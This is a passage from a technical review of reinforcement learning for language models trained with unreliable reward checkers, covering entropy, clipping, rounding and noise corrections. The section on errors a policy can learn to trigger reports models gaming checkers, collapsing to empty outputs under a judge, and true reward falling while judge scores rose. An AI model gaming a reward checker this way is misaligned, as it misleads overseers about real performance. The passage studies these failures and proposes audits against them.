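This is the same as the bracketed expression in the random-walk formula for a constant reward, so the thresholds for β are again about 0.18 and 0.82. The two match because the second-order change depends on the squared advantage, which is the same whether the advantage came from a coin flip or from a constant.

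However, the formulas give different rates of entropy change. Chen and colleagues analyse a natural-gradient update, which takes much larger random steps than plain REINFORCE when one action's probability is close to 1. For an action with a probability of 0.99, the expected rise in entropy per update is about 10,000 times that of plain REINFORCE, given equal step sizes and squared advantages.

This difference changes the long-run behaviour. Plain REINFORCE ends up spending almost all its time near certainty. For the natural gradient, the same small-step calculation shows that the time the policy spends around a logit θ is proportional to β(1 − β), which is also the rate at which β changes with θ. These factors cancel when converting from θ to β, so over a long run the policy visits every value of β between 0 and 1 equally often. Coin-flip rewards would then keep the policy moving without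 making it settle near either action.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose without clipping and fell with it. Both formulas predict a rise for a policy that starts out nearly certain of most tokens. Neither formula reliably predicts a language model's entropy in the long run, because the model's parameters affect many positions at once.

Removing clipping can also make training unstable. When R1-Distill-Llama-8B was trained on random rewards without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps. Around step 150, its gradients exploded and its accuracy dropped sharply.

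### Rounding errors that change clipping

The number format a training program uses for probabilities can also affect entropy. Many programs use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that covers a wide range of values but has few significant digits. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) describes how common training software rounds the old and new log-probabilities to this format before calculating their ratio.

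Bfloat16 values between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, so rounding can change a log-probability of that magnitude by up to about 0.031. Two such errors in opposite directions can change the probability ratio by about 6%, nearly a third of the 20% change that clipping usually allows.

Petrenko and colleagues prove that rounding makes the calculated ratio too high on average. Tokens then reach the upper limit too early and the lower limit too late, and both errors tend to lower entropy. The researchers also counted clipped tokens and found that rounding increased the number at the upper limit and reduced the number at the lower one. These counts are important evidence because the average error can be tiny. For a token in the range above, the ratio is only about 0.03% too high if the two rounding errors are independent.

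The number format used in training can change whether entropy rises or falls. Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen-3-8B on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates simulated apps and a program tests the result. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit. Entropy collapsed in the original run but rose after they kept the log-probabilities in full precision and switched training from bfloat16 to float16, which has more significant digits.

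This comparison shows that software can cause a collapse even when the reward oracle works. Petrenko and colleagues suggest that some collapses reported in earlier work may have had this cause. The comparison changed both the rounding and the training format, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also used real rewards, so it doesn't test training on coin-flip rewards.

### Recognising an oracle that no longer gives information

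If an oracle silently starts returning random scores during GRPO training, entropy will probably fall if the clipping limits are equal and may rise if there is no upper limit. Neither change is enough to identify the fault, and the Qwen-Math results show that benchmark scores can rise even when rewards are random.

The average training reward can be more informative. With 128 prompts and 16 outputs per prompt, the average of fair coin-flip rewards is within about 0.02 of 0.5 in 95% of batches, however much the model changes. If benchmark accuracy rises while the training reward stays this flat, the trainer has a reason to inspect the oracle.

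This warning sign is absent if the checker works but a script attaches its scores to the wrong outputs. The average reward still matches the model's true success rate and can rise or fall with it. A trainer can detect this fault by inserting a few outputs known to be right or wrong into a batch and looking at the advantages that reach the update. Running the checker separately on the same outputs wouldn't reveal the fault, because the checker scores them correctly.

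## Experiments on language models that reweight successes and failures

Other researchers kept the verdicts correct but changed how strongly training responds to passes and to failures. Two groups concluded that entropy collapses because training reinforces successes. If that held generally, an oracle that wrongly fails most outputs would keep entropy high.

### The covariance rule

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, relate each change in entropy to the advantages. For a softmax policy with a separate logit z(a) for each action, raising one logit changes entropy at the rate

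∂H/∂z(a) = −π(a) × (log π(a) + H).

An update changes every logit by some amount Δz(a). Adding up the effects gives

ΔH ≈ −Σ π(a) × (log π(a) + H) × Δz(a) = −Cov(log π(a), Δz(a)).

The sum is a covariance because the policy's average of log π(a) is −H, so the bracket is log π(a) minus its own mean. Under the natural policy gradient, the average logit change is the step size η times the advantage A(a), and therefore

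ΔH ≈ −η × Cov(log π(a), A(a)).

Entropy falls if likely actions tend to have high advantages, and rises if unlikely ones do. For plain REINFORCE with advantages that average zero, the covariance uses π(a) × A(a) instead of A(a).

The same formula gives the change in entropy from a single plain REINFORCE sample. For the three-design policy (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), which has an entropy of 0.80, with a step size of 0.1 and an advantage of −1, sampling the likely design A raises entropy by about 0.014, while sampling the rare design C lowers it by about 0.032. An advantage of +1 reverses both changes. If every sample gets the same advantage, the average change is zero to first order, as it is under a constant reward.

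Cui and colleagues tested the rule on Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using each batch for a single update and treating a whole answer as one action. The covariance and the fall in entropy followed similar curves, and the covariance stayed positive throughout training. It was smaller on hard problems, where the model's confidence is less predictive of whether an answer is right.

The positive and negative effects of individual tokens nearly cancel. In the first training step, the covariance term averaged 0.003 across all tokens, but the top half averaged 0.152, so the bottom half must have averaged about −0.146. A modest systematic error in the verdicts could make the overall average either positive or negative.

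The rule may be less exact in ordinary training. Its derivation assumes small steps and separate logits, but a language model's parameters affect many tokens at once.

Researchers also disagree about how a fall in entropy affects accuracy. In 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, Cui and colleagues found that the first 200 of 2,400 updates accounted for 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain. They fitted accuracy as −a × exp(H) + b, where H is entropy and a and b are constants for each model and dataset, and concluded that training trades entropy for accuracy. But in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Jin, Gao and colleagues held entropy near its starting level with an adaptive bonus, and accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems still rose, to a higher level than without the bonus. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026)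 reports a run in which a 7B model's entropy fell close to zero early, but the model still solved 71.0% of MATH-500.

### Why the sign should make no difference on average

The most extreme way to reweight successes and failures is to train on only one of them. Zhu and colleagues called learning from failures alone surprisingly effective in the title of a 2025 paper. *AGPO* (2026) restates their more general method, W-REINFORCE, which gives each correct answer a reward of +λ and each wrong one −1, so that setting λ to zero leaves only the failures.

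A short calculation shows how little this choice can do in exact REINFORCE. Let p be the model's probability of solving a problem, and let training give every pass a weight w and every failure a weight −v. The average update is then proportional to

w × ∂p/∂θ − v × ∂(1 − p)/∂θ = (w + v) × ∂p/∂θ.

The average update depends only on the sum of the weights placed on rewarding passes and punishing failures. Rewarding passes with +1 and ignoring failures therefore gives the same average update as ignoring passes and punishing failures with −1, because the two reward schemes differ by a constant, which cancels on average. To first order, they must also have the same effect on entropy.

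Individual runs of success-only and failure-only training can still differ because their updates have different noise. If the model solves a problem in 1% of tries, a batch of 64 tries has a 53% chance of containing no successes. Success-only training then makes no update, while failure-only training makes one that is mostly noise.

In GRPO the weights depend on the success rate p, but the average update for each problem still points in the same direction. With large groups, success-only training multiplies ∂p/∂θ by √((1 − p)/p) and failure-only training multiplies it by √(p/(1 − p)). At p = 0.1 these factors are 3 and 0.33, so success-only training concentrates on hard problems and failure-only training on easy ones.

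### Training on one sign only

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once using only tokens with advantages of zero or more and once using only tokens with advantages of zero or less. The table shows results averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, with 64 attempts per problem.

| Training | Final entropy | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once |
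|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| GRPO, all advantages | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Only zero or positive | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
| Only zero or negative | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |

Final entropy differed by a factor of 60, but average accuracy differed by less than half a percentage point. The failure-only model solved more problems at least once, which suggests its answers were more varied. It did worse outside mathematics. On the programming problems in LiveCodeBench, its accuracy stayed at 3.6% after training, while the success-only model reached 10.9% and GRPO reached 12.4%.

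Jin and colleagues explain the entropy gap by noting that a model samples likely tokens most often, so a positive advantage makes those tokens even more likely and a negative one makes them less likely. This explanation omits rare tokens, which have larger individual effects that cancel the frequent small ones if all advantages are equal. The sign of the advantage alone therefore can't produce the gap in the exact average update. The weighting of problems can't explain it either. Success-only training favours hard problems, where Cui and colleagues measured smaller covariances, so this weighting should have slowed the loss of entropy.

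Clipping is a better candidate. Only clip-high applies in success-only training, and it lowered entropy in the coin-flip experiments, while only clip-low applies in failure-only training, and it raised entropy. But clipping can't be the only cause of entropy collapse, because GRPO without clipping still ended at an entropy of 0.067. Running success-only and failure-only training without clipping would show how much of the gap clipping causes.

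### Giving failures more weight

Decugis and colleagues varied the balance between successes and failures more gradually. Their method, AsymGRPO, subtracts the group mean from each reward and divides the negative advantages by a number δ. A δ of 0.5 doubles the weight on failures, and a δ above 1 reduces it. They trained a 7B Qwen model and a 32B model, Code World Model, on 25,000 competitive programming problems.

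In the 7B runs, entropy fell more slowly with δ below 1 and faster with δ above 1. The effect on accuracy was less clear. In the table, pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt and pass@100 is the share of problems that at least one of 100 attempts solves.

| 7B model | LiveCodeBench v6, pass@1 | LiveCodeBench v6, pass@100 | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
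| Before reinforcement learning | 15.2% | 52.2% | 32.6% | 78.1% |
| REINFORCE, no baseline | 29.4% | 55.8% | not reported | not reported |
| GRPO, mean subtracted | 37.4% | 62.5% | 37.9% | 81.4% |
| AsymGRPO, δ = 0.5 | 35.7% | 60.5% | 43.1% | 79.2% |

Doubling the weight on failures raised pass@1 in mathematics (AIME), which this training did not cover, but lowered pass@100 on both AIME and LiveCodeBench. Most of these differences are small compared with the standard deviations, which were about 2 points for pass@1 on LiveCodeBench and 5 on AIME. The standard deviations come from resampling each model's answers, so they don't include variation between training runs.

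Decugis and colleagues found a clearer difference in the weights. They subtracted the initial weights from the trained ones in the output head, the matrix that turns the model's last internal vector into logits. Singular value decomposition splits this change into independent directions, ordered from largest to smallest. After 500 steps, the largest direction accounted for 84–95% of the squared change under every method they list. Later in training, its share was still 78–96% in 7B runs that put extra weight on failures or used no baseline, but about 62% for GRPO. The researchers call this concentration in one direction rank-1 collapse.

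The proposed explanation starts from the gradient for a single token, which is the advantage times the outer product of an error vector and the model's internal vector. Part of the internal vector is common to nearly all tokens, and the rest varies. Wrong answers go wrong in many different ways, so their varying parts mostly cancel in the sum and leave the common part. Correct answers resemble each other more, and the correlation between their varying parts was 2.4 to 4.4 times as high as for failures. The common direction lowered the logits of nearly the whole vocabulary, especially text in other languages and words that don't occur in code.

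An intervention supports this account. Periodically moving the last four layers back toward their initial weights erased most of the gains of AsymGRPO with δ = 0.5, but helped GRPO. Most of what the failure-weighted model learned was apparently in those layers.

At 32B, the largest direction accounted for 45.6% of the change when failures got extra weight and 2.2% with GRPO. Decugis and colleagues conclude that the problem shrinks with model size, and also report smaller performance gaps. However, the 32B run used a δ of 0.8, which increases the weight on failures by only a quarter. The 7B runs used 0.3 and 0.5, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of δ.

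It is also uncertain whether concentrating the change in one direction does harm. The scheduled method, FADE, weights successes and failures equally until entropy falls below a target, then increases the weight on failures. It also gives hard problems more weight early in training. The largest direction ended with 54% of the change when the entropy target was 0.5 and 91% when it was 1.3, yet the run with the higher target had a better pass@1 on AIME 2025, at 31.3% against 27.8%.

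### A drift term that should cancel

Decugis and colleagues explain the entropy results by adding a term to the covariance rule:

ΔH ≈ η × [(m_S − m_F) × H − Cov(A, log π)].

Here m_S and m_F are the total weights on successes and failures, and their difference is the average advantage. According to the text, a positive difference accelerates entropy collapse, but the formula as printed implies the opposite, since a positive first term raises entropy.

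Even with its sign reversed to match the text, the formula would be wrong for exact on-policy training. Suppose a policy splits evenly over three actions and every action has an advantage of +1. The covariance is zero, and entropy is at its maximum of 1.10. The average update is also zero, so entropy shouldn't change to first order. But with a step size of 0.1, the printed formula gives a rise to 1.21, which is impossible, and the sign-reversed version gives a fall to 0.99.

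The error is in the fourth step of the proof. The earlier steps use the advantage A only in the average of A × ∂ log π/∂θ, which stays the same if every advantage rises by a constant. The fourth step replaces this with the average of A × log π, which would change. Subtracting the means first would have given the covariance and no drift.

In the exact calculation, AsymGRPO's weights on a pass and a failure add up to 1 − p + p/δ. With δ = 0.5, the sum is 1 + p, so despite the asymmetric weights, the method only takes somewhat larger steps than GRPO, especially on easy problems, where p is high.

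The measurements by Decugis and colleagues don't depend on the formula. Across their methods, entropy tracked the ratio of positive to negative weight, adjusted for the success rate. Their training used clipping and was asynchronous, so slightly older versions of the model generated some of the outputs. The data support the claim that extra weight on failures slowed the loss of entropy in that setting, but they don't show that a non-zero average advantage changes entropy by itself.

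### When the samples come from an older policy

A constant no longer cancels if a different policy wrote the outputs and the update doesn't correct for this. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, studied this case. Their method, AsymRE, samples outputs from an older policy μ and trains the current policy π to maximise the average of

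(r − V) × log π(output),

where r is the reward and V is an adjustable baseline.

Lowering the baseline V by a constant adds that constant times log π to the objective, which rewards the current policy π for imitating the old policy μ. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) both interpret the method this way. In on-policy training, π and μ are the same and the added gradient averages to zero, so the baseline doesn't affect the average update.

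If V is below the old policy's average reward, training converges to

π(a) = max(0, μ(a) × (r(a) − V) − τ) / (average reward − V),

where the constant τ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Once V reaches the average reward, the policy usually collapses to a single action.

Suppose designs A, B and C earn 1, 0.5 and 0, and the old policy picks them 5%, 60% and 35% of the time, for an average reward of 0.35. With V = 0, the new policy picks A 14% of the time and B 86%. If each new policy supplies the samples for the next round, the odds of A against B double every round, and A overtakes B in the fourth. With V = 0.35, the policy always picks B after the first round, because B has the largest value of μ × (r − V). Later samples never contain A, so the policy can't learn to pick it.

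Arnal and colleagues saw the same threshold in a bandit with 100 actions and then in language models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH dataset with rewards of 1 and −1, updating the sampling policy only every 250 steps. Accuracy generally improved as they raised the baseline toward the group's mean reward, but collapsed when the baseline reached or exceeded the mean. All seven runs with the baseline at the mean collapsed. Setting it 0.1 lower made training more stable. Entropy also fell sharply with high baselines.

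A later comparison in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) gives some support to lowering the baseline. AsymRE averaged 48.4% over seven mathematics benchmarks and GRPO averaged 46.4%, although GRPO did better on three. Decugis and colleagues also report results for AsymRE, but they describe it as raising the baseline by 0.01. Arnal and colleagues recommend lowering the baseline, so those results don't test their advice.

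Extra weight on failures thus made entropy collapse in Arnal and colleagues' experiments but kept it higher in the other two sets. Much of the difference probably comes from the probability ratios in PPO and GRPO, which largely correct for old samples until clipping takes effect. AsymRE has no such ratio, and its samples could be 250 updates old. *ASymPO* (2026) describes a related problem in asynchronous training. Without a common reference policy, the contributions of positive and negative advantages can stop balancing even if the advantages sum to zero.

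### When the failures come from a broken oracle

Results from experiments with correct verdicts apply best when grader crashes are equally likely for every output, because such crashes do not change how the outputs rank. Even then, doubling the weight on failures would also double the weight on correct outputs wrongly marked as failures.

If crashes depend on the output, the covariance rule predicts changes in entropy better than any general claim about failures. Suppose the three-design policy receives −1 for a crash and 0 for anything else. Average entropy rises by about 0.010 per update if only the common design A crashes, and falls by about 0.003 if only the rare design C crashes. A simulator that fails on unusual circuits would therefore narrow the policy, even though every non-zero reward is negative.

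In a neural network, false failures can also lower the probability of correct outputs. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) proves that if all the outputs in a group have similar gradients and the failures dominate the update, every sampled output becomes less likely, including the correct ones.

If the oracle fails every answer, reweighting can't help GRPO because all the advantages are zero. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* describes a 7B model that came close to this state by itself. It was trained with Clip-Cov, which blocks updates on a few tokens with high covariance. Between steps 3,600 and 4,000, its answers grew to the length limit, it stopped marking its final answers, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2%. Most updates in that period had no differences in reward to learn from, and accuracy stayed near zero.

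When training uses old samples without a probability ratio, a constant failure value changes the policy on average, and its sign determines the direction. Suppose the old policy chose evenly between two actions, earlier updates have raised the current policy's probability of one action to 55%, and every sample now has an advantage of −1. On average, each update pushes the current policy further from the old one. With a step size of 0.1, the average path reaches 99% after about 78 updates, compared with about 24,000 for the random walk with fresh samples. An advantage of +1 would instead pull the policy back to an even split.

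Arnal and colleagues' lower baseline would offer some protection during a simulator outage. If every output in a group fails, subtracting the group mean and then adding 0.1 gives each output an advantage of +0.1. The model would then imitate its older version, including that version's mistakes, until the simulator worked again.

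## Experiments on language models with partly wrong verdicts

Most real checkers are informative but make some mistakes. To measure the effect of these mistakes, researchers reverse a known share of a trusted checker's verdicts during training, then test the trained model with the original checker. Four such studies found effects ranging from no visible drop in performance to almost complete failure.

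### Crossing J = 0

Rad and colleagues tested their rule about the sign of J on Qwen2.5-3B, a small general-purpose model. They trained it with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems, using groups of eight programs and no KL penalty. They checked each program with a test suite, then reversed some of the verdicts at random, independently for each program. The table shows accuracy on 594 other problems after 1,410 updates, averaged over five runs. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of them.

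| J | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of change matches the theory, but the speed doesn't. A J of −0.1 should change the model more slowly than a J of 0.3, yet it destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing model may write longer answers that hit the length limit. Those answers score zero whatever their quality, which adds false negatives and lowers J further. Shared parameters may also contribute, since one harmful learned behavior can break the answers to every problem at once.

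False positives harm training more than false negatives at the same J, as the equations for GRPO predict when a model starts at about 13% accuracy. At that accuracy, a checker whose only error is to reject 70% of correct programs still accepts no wrong ones. If its only error is instead to accept 70% of wrong programs, only 18% of the programs it accepts are correct.

The same equations predict the reverse once the model solves a problem more than half the time. The measured difference is small, about eight of the 594 problems. The result supports avoiding false positives on hard problems, but not a general rule.

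All the runs with positive J were still short of any clear endpoint, so they can't show whether noisy training would eventually catch up.

### Flipping whole groups or single outputs

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found much smaller losses, partly because of how they distributed the errors. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 short Python problems, with 16 outputs per group. Each program's reward was the fraction of three tests it passed. In the main experiment, they chose at random, once per group, whether to reverse every test result for all 16 outputs.

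| Share of groups flipped | Average reward late in training |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0.355 |

These figures average three to six runs per setting on 90 validation problems. At 20%, the estimated loss is 0.6 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval extends to a loss of 2.9 points.

Flipping the verdicts on 10% of individual outputs did more damage than flipping the verdicts on 10% of groups. The next table gives the best reward during training for Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B, a model from another developer.

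| What each random draw reversed | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results in a group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's results across a group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All results for one output | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test result for one output | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Most of the rows with errors rest on one or two runs, but the algebra suggests why whole-group flips are milder. Reversing a whole group changes every reward r to 1 − r. The spread stays the same and each advantage changes sign. If this happens to a share p of groups, the average advantage is

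p × (−A) + (1 − p) × A = (1 − 2p) × A.

Flipping the verdicts 20% of the time leaves 60% of the original signal on average, still in the right direction. If all 16 outputs fail, the flip turns them all into passes, and GRPO still makes no update.

Flipping each verdict independently, by contrast, adds false passes to groups in which every response failed. At a 10% flip rate, 81% of such groups of 16 would contain at least one false pass.

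At a 50% flip rate, the average advantage should be zero, yet the best reward averaged 0.599, compared with 0.487 before training. Plesner and colleagues point to the −0.25 penalty for answers without a code block. They never flipped this penalty, so the model could still learn to put its answers in code blocks.

### A grid that cannot separate the two errors

Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately. The table gives the best reward for each combination, and nearly every cell is based on a single training run.

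| False negatives | 5% false positives | 15% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.892 | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.887 | 0.878 |
| 15% | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.893 | 0.896 | 0.886 |
| 30% | 0.900 | 0.893 | 0.869 | 0.875 | 0.864 |
| 40% | 0.891 | 0.901 | 0.895 | 0.851 | 0.823 |
| 50% | 0.896 | 0.860 | 0.888 | 0.843 | 0.781 |

The grid looks like a way to find out which error is worse, but it can't answer that question. For each group, one draw with probability a decided whether to turn all passes into failures, and another with probability b decided whether to turn all failures into passes. Leaving aside the format penalty, there are three possible results:

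- Neither change happens, with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), and the advantages are correct.
- Both happen, with probability ab, and every advantage changes sign.
- Only one happens, with probability a + b − 2ab, and all rewards are equal, so the advantages are zero.

Swapping a and b leaves all three probabilities unchanged, so the two cells that combine 15% and 50% have the same training signal. Their results were 0.886 and 0.860, a gap that roughly measures the variation between runs.

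Gupta and Joshi cite this study for the advice that a checker should put precision first, which means avoiding false positives above all. Plesner and colleagues now say their grid can't support that preference.

### Flipping 40% of questions

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the reward for every answer to some of them. With 40% of questions reversed, J was only 0.2, but accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. Training collapsed when 50% of questions were reversed.

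Lv and colleagues flipped the verdicts for whole questions because they expected flips of single outputs only to slow learning. Plesner and colleagues' results suggest that such flips do more than that under GRPO, but Lv and colleagues used PPO, in which a second network estimates the baseline. If the model gets all four attempts at a question wrong and a flip marks them all as right, PPO can reinforce all four, whereas under GRPO the question would have no effect on training.

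In another run, Lv and colleagues never checked the answers. The model earned 0.025 each time it used one of 40 phrases common in good reasoning, up to a total of 1. Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then fell because the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space for an answer. Since most of the rise from 5% needed no verdicts on correctness, the small loss at 40% is weaker evidence about the effect of noise than it seems.

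Llama-3.1-8B did badly in the same experiment. Lv and colleagues report that it tolerated noise poorly and had weak results even with correct rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, it collapsed when the verdicts on 30% of questions were flipped, although J was 0.4, where the theory predicts only slower learning.

*Mirage or Method?* (2025) attributes such differences to how well a model already fits the task. Its experiments with spurious rewards gave no meaningful gains for Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, or for either of the two models tested on difficult logic problems. Llama may instead be harder to train. Even with correct verdicts, Llama 3.1 8B peaked at 0.658 and then fell to 0.505 in Plesner and colleagues' runs.

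### Correcting for known error rates

*Noise-corrected GRPO* reports larger losses than the other studies and tests a remedy. Most of its experiments use Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table gives some of the final accuracies, measured on GSM8K for the two smaller models and on the harder MATH benchmark for the other two.

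| Model | False positives, false negatives | Correct verdicts | Noisy, uncorrected | Noisy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10%, 20% | 74.33% | 69.40% | 71.17% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 40%, 50% | 74.33% | 48.38% | 56.34% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10%, 20% | 65.69% | 59.84% | 71.04% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40%, 50% | 65.69% | 34.98% | 38.53% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30%, 40% | 52.76% | 52.56% | 53.02% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30%, 40% | 52.24% | 24.87% | 31.58% |

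Across all settings, noise lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Llama-3.2-3B was least affected and a Qwen model lost more than half its accuracy, so Lv and colleagues' contrast between the two families isn't general. Llama-3.2-3B may also have had little gain to lose, if training with correct verdicts had hardly improved it.

The correction replaces the rewards 1 and 0 with two numbers, x for a pass and y for a failure. It chooses them so that a right output earns 1 on average and a wrong one earns 0:

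(1 − FN) × x + FN × y = 1

FP × x + (1 − FP) × y = 0.

The solution is

x = (1 − FP) / J and y = −FP / J.

This correction, from the theory of wrong verdicts, subtracts FP from each verdict and divides the result by J. It is undefined when J is zero.

In Dr. GRPO, the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/J, which restores the average gradient that correct verdicts would give. In these runs, this also increases the reward's weight relative to the KL penalty, by a factor of ten when J is 0.1. Uncorrected runs with a smaller KL coefficient would show how much of the benefit comes from this increase in weight.

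The correction should at best match training on correct verdicts, yet Llama-3.2-1B scored more than five points higher with the correction than with correct verdicts. *Noise-corrected GRPO* suggests a regularising effect, but variation between runs or a poorly tuned baseline could also explain the gap.

Standard GRPO needs another step, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor 1/J. The method therefore divides by an estimate of the standard deviation that correct verdicts would have had. It takes the variance of the corrected rewards and subtracts the part that comes from checker errors:

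true variance ≈ variance of corrected rewards − [m × FN(1 − FN) + (1 − m) × FP(1 − FP)] / J²,

where m is the mean corrected reward. Suppose that both error rates are 20% and the model succeeds 10% of the time. The corrected rewards have a variance of 0.534, of which the errors account for 0.444. That leaves 0.09, which is the true variance, 0.1 × 0.9.

The formula estimates variance poorly when the group is small. With one pass among eight outputs and the same error rates, it gives about −0.10, but a variance can't be negative. The method then substitutes a small positive minimum, which determines the size of the update.

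### What the correction must know in advance

Both error rates must be known before training. To estimate them for existing reward models, *Noise-corrected GRPO* set aside 20% of the GSM8K training problems, about 1,494. It changed numbers in half of the correct answers to make them wrong, then counted each reward model's mistakes. AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. The paper's sample-size formula puts the estimate of J for this model within about 18% of the true value, with 95% confidence.

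With the estimated rates, the correction raised Dr. GRPO's accuracy on GSM8K by 2.3 to 6.7 points. In code generation, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong programs, the gains were 0.1 and 1.5 points.

The evidence for standard GRPO is weaker. Without the variance step, the correction should change nothing, but accuracy in one comparison fell from 76.47% to 72.82%. If both runs used the same pass/fail rewards, this 3.65-point drop is chance variation, and it is larger than the full method's gains of 2.7 and 2.8 points.

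Altered answers may differ from the mistakes a model makes by itself. The experiments also use one pair of error rates for all prompts and all of training, although error rates can change as the model learns.

### Accuracy without entropy

In their main results, Rad and colleagues, Lv and colleagues and *Noise-corrected GRPO* report accuracy. Plesner and colleagues add response length and the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. None of the four studies includes entropy among its main results, so these experiments can't directly show whether wrong verdicts made a policy nearly deterministic.

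With correct verdicts, Plesner and colleagues' model solved 81.4% of problems in a single attempt and 89.4% in at least one of 16. When the verdicts were flipped in 40% of groups, the figures were 75.6% and 89.4%, and at 50% they were 55.1% and 76.7%. The widening gap between the single-attempt and 16-attempt figures indirectly suggests that the outputs stayed varied while accuracy fell. This evidence is weak because each figure is the best value reached during training and rests on two runs.

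### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Gupta and Joshi explain many of the conflicting results by whether the policy can influence the checker's errors. All four studies injected errors at random, so the policy could not make a false pass more likely by changing how it wrote an answer. Such errors mostly slow learning, but they can also lower final accuracy if training is short or a KL penalty limits how far the model can change. *Noise-corrected GRPO* used a fixed number of epochs, a KL penalty and no clipping, which may explain its larger losses in accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring clipping in a short test raised the accuracy of noisy training by about six points.

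Errors that depend on a feature of the output are more dangerous if the model can learn to produce that feature. Gupta and Joshi describe controlled arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, in which a checker accepted any output with a chosen feature. One feature reduced final accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%, while final accuracy was 64.3% with another. The damage depended on how often the model produced the feature before training and how much advantage the feature earned. When the checker accepted the feature only half the time, the model didn't exploit it.

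These failures can also make the policy nearly deterministic. Gupta and Joshi cite a study with a language-model judge in which five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a collapse in Qwen2.5-3B, which was rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. By step 846, the model was giving the final answer 0 to unrelated science questions, even after working out the right answer in its reasoning. Every output in the group agreed and earned the full reward, so a group-relative method would have had no reward differences to learn from.

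Systematic errors don't always lead to collapse. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which false passes from incomplete software tests raised the training reward without affecting accuracy on other problems. The false passes didn't become more common over 800 steps, so the model evidently didn't learn to exploit them.

Wrong answer labels do more harm than randomly flipped verdicts, because the same wrong answer earns a reward every time the question appears. Bridgewater (2026) describes experiments in which wrong labels reduced test accuracy by over 9%. Earlier work had found only a small loss from labels that were supposedly all wrong, but many of them turned out to be right. Gupta and Joshi add that correcting for error rates failed on wrong labels even with the true rates, and only rechecking the labels helped.

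Judge models can make both random and learnable errors. Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a judge, a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's true reward peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 after 39 steps, then fell while the judge's scores kept rising. That pattern is consistent with a learnable error, although the researchers didn't identify one.

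### Auditing a sample of verdicts

Correcting for average error rates can't stop a policy from exploiting a checker, because every output that passes still gets a higher reward than every output that fails. The training record doesn't show which passes are false, and Moya and colleagues prove that no correction based only on that record can guarantee fewer wrongly accepted outputs without putting correct outputs at risk.

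They propose checking some accepted outputs by other means and adding a correction to the update. The correction lowers the probability of the errors found and raises that of right answers, but it must be strong enough to outweigh the checker's reward. In their language-model experiment, the correction made correctness rise instead of fall.

A standard technique from survey sampling shows what auditing can do in principle. Suppose that a trusted checker audits each output with probability s, chosen independently of the output. An unaudited output keeps its verdict as its reward, while an audited one gets

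verdict + (truth − verdict) / s.

The average reward is verdict + s × (truth − verdict) / s, which equals the truth. This holds for any pattern of errors, including those that a policy can trigger, and the trainer doesn't have to know the error rates. However, the method makes the reward noisier. If s is 10%, a false pass earns 1 nine times out of ten and −9 the other time. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would distort these values, so the method suits plain REINFORCE or Dr. GRPO better. None of the experiments described here tested the method.

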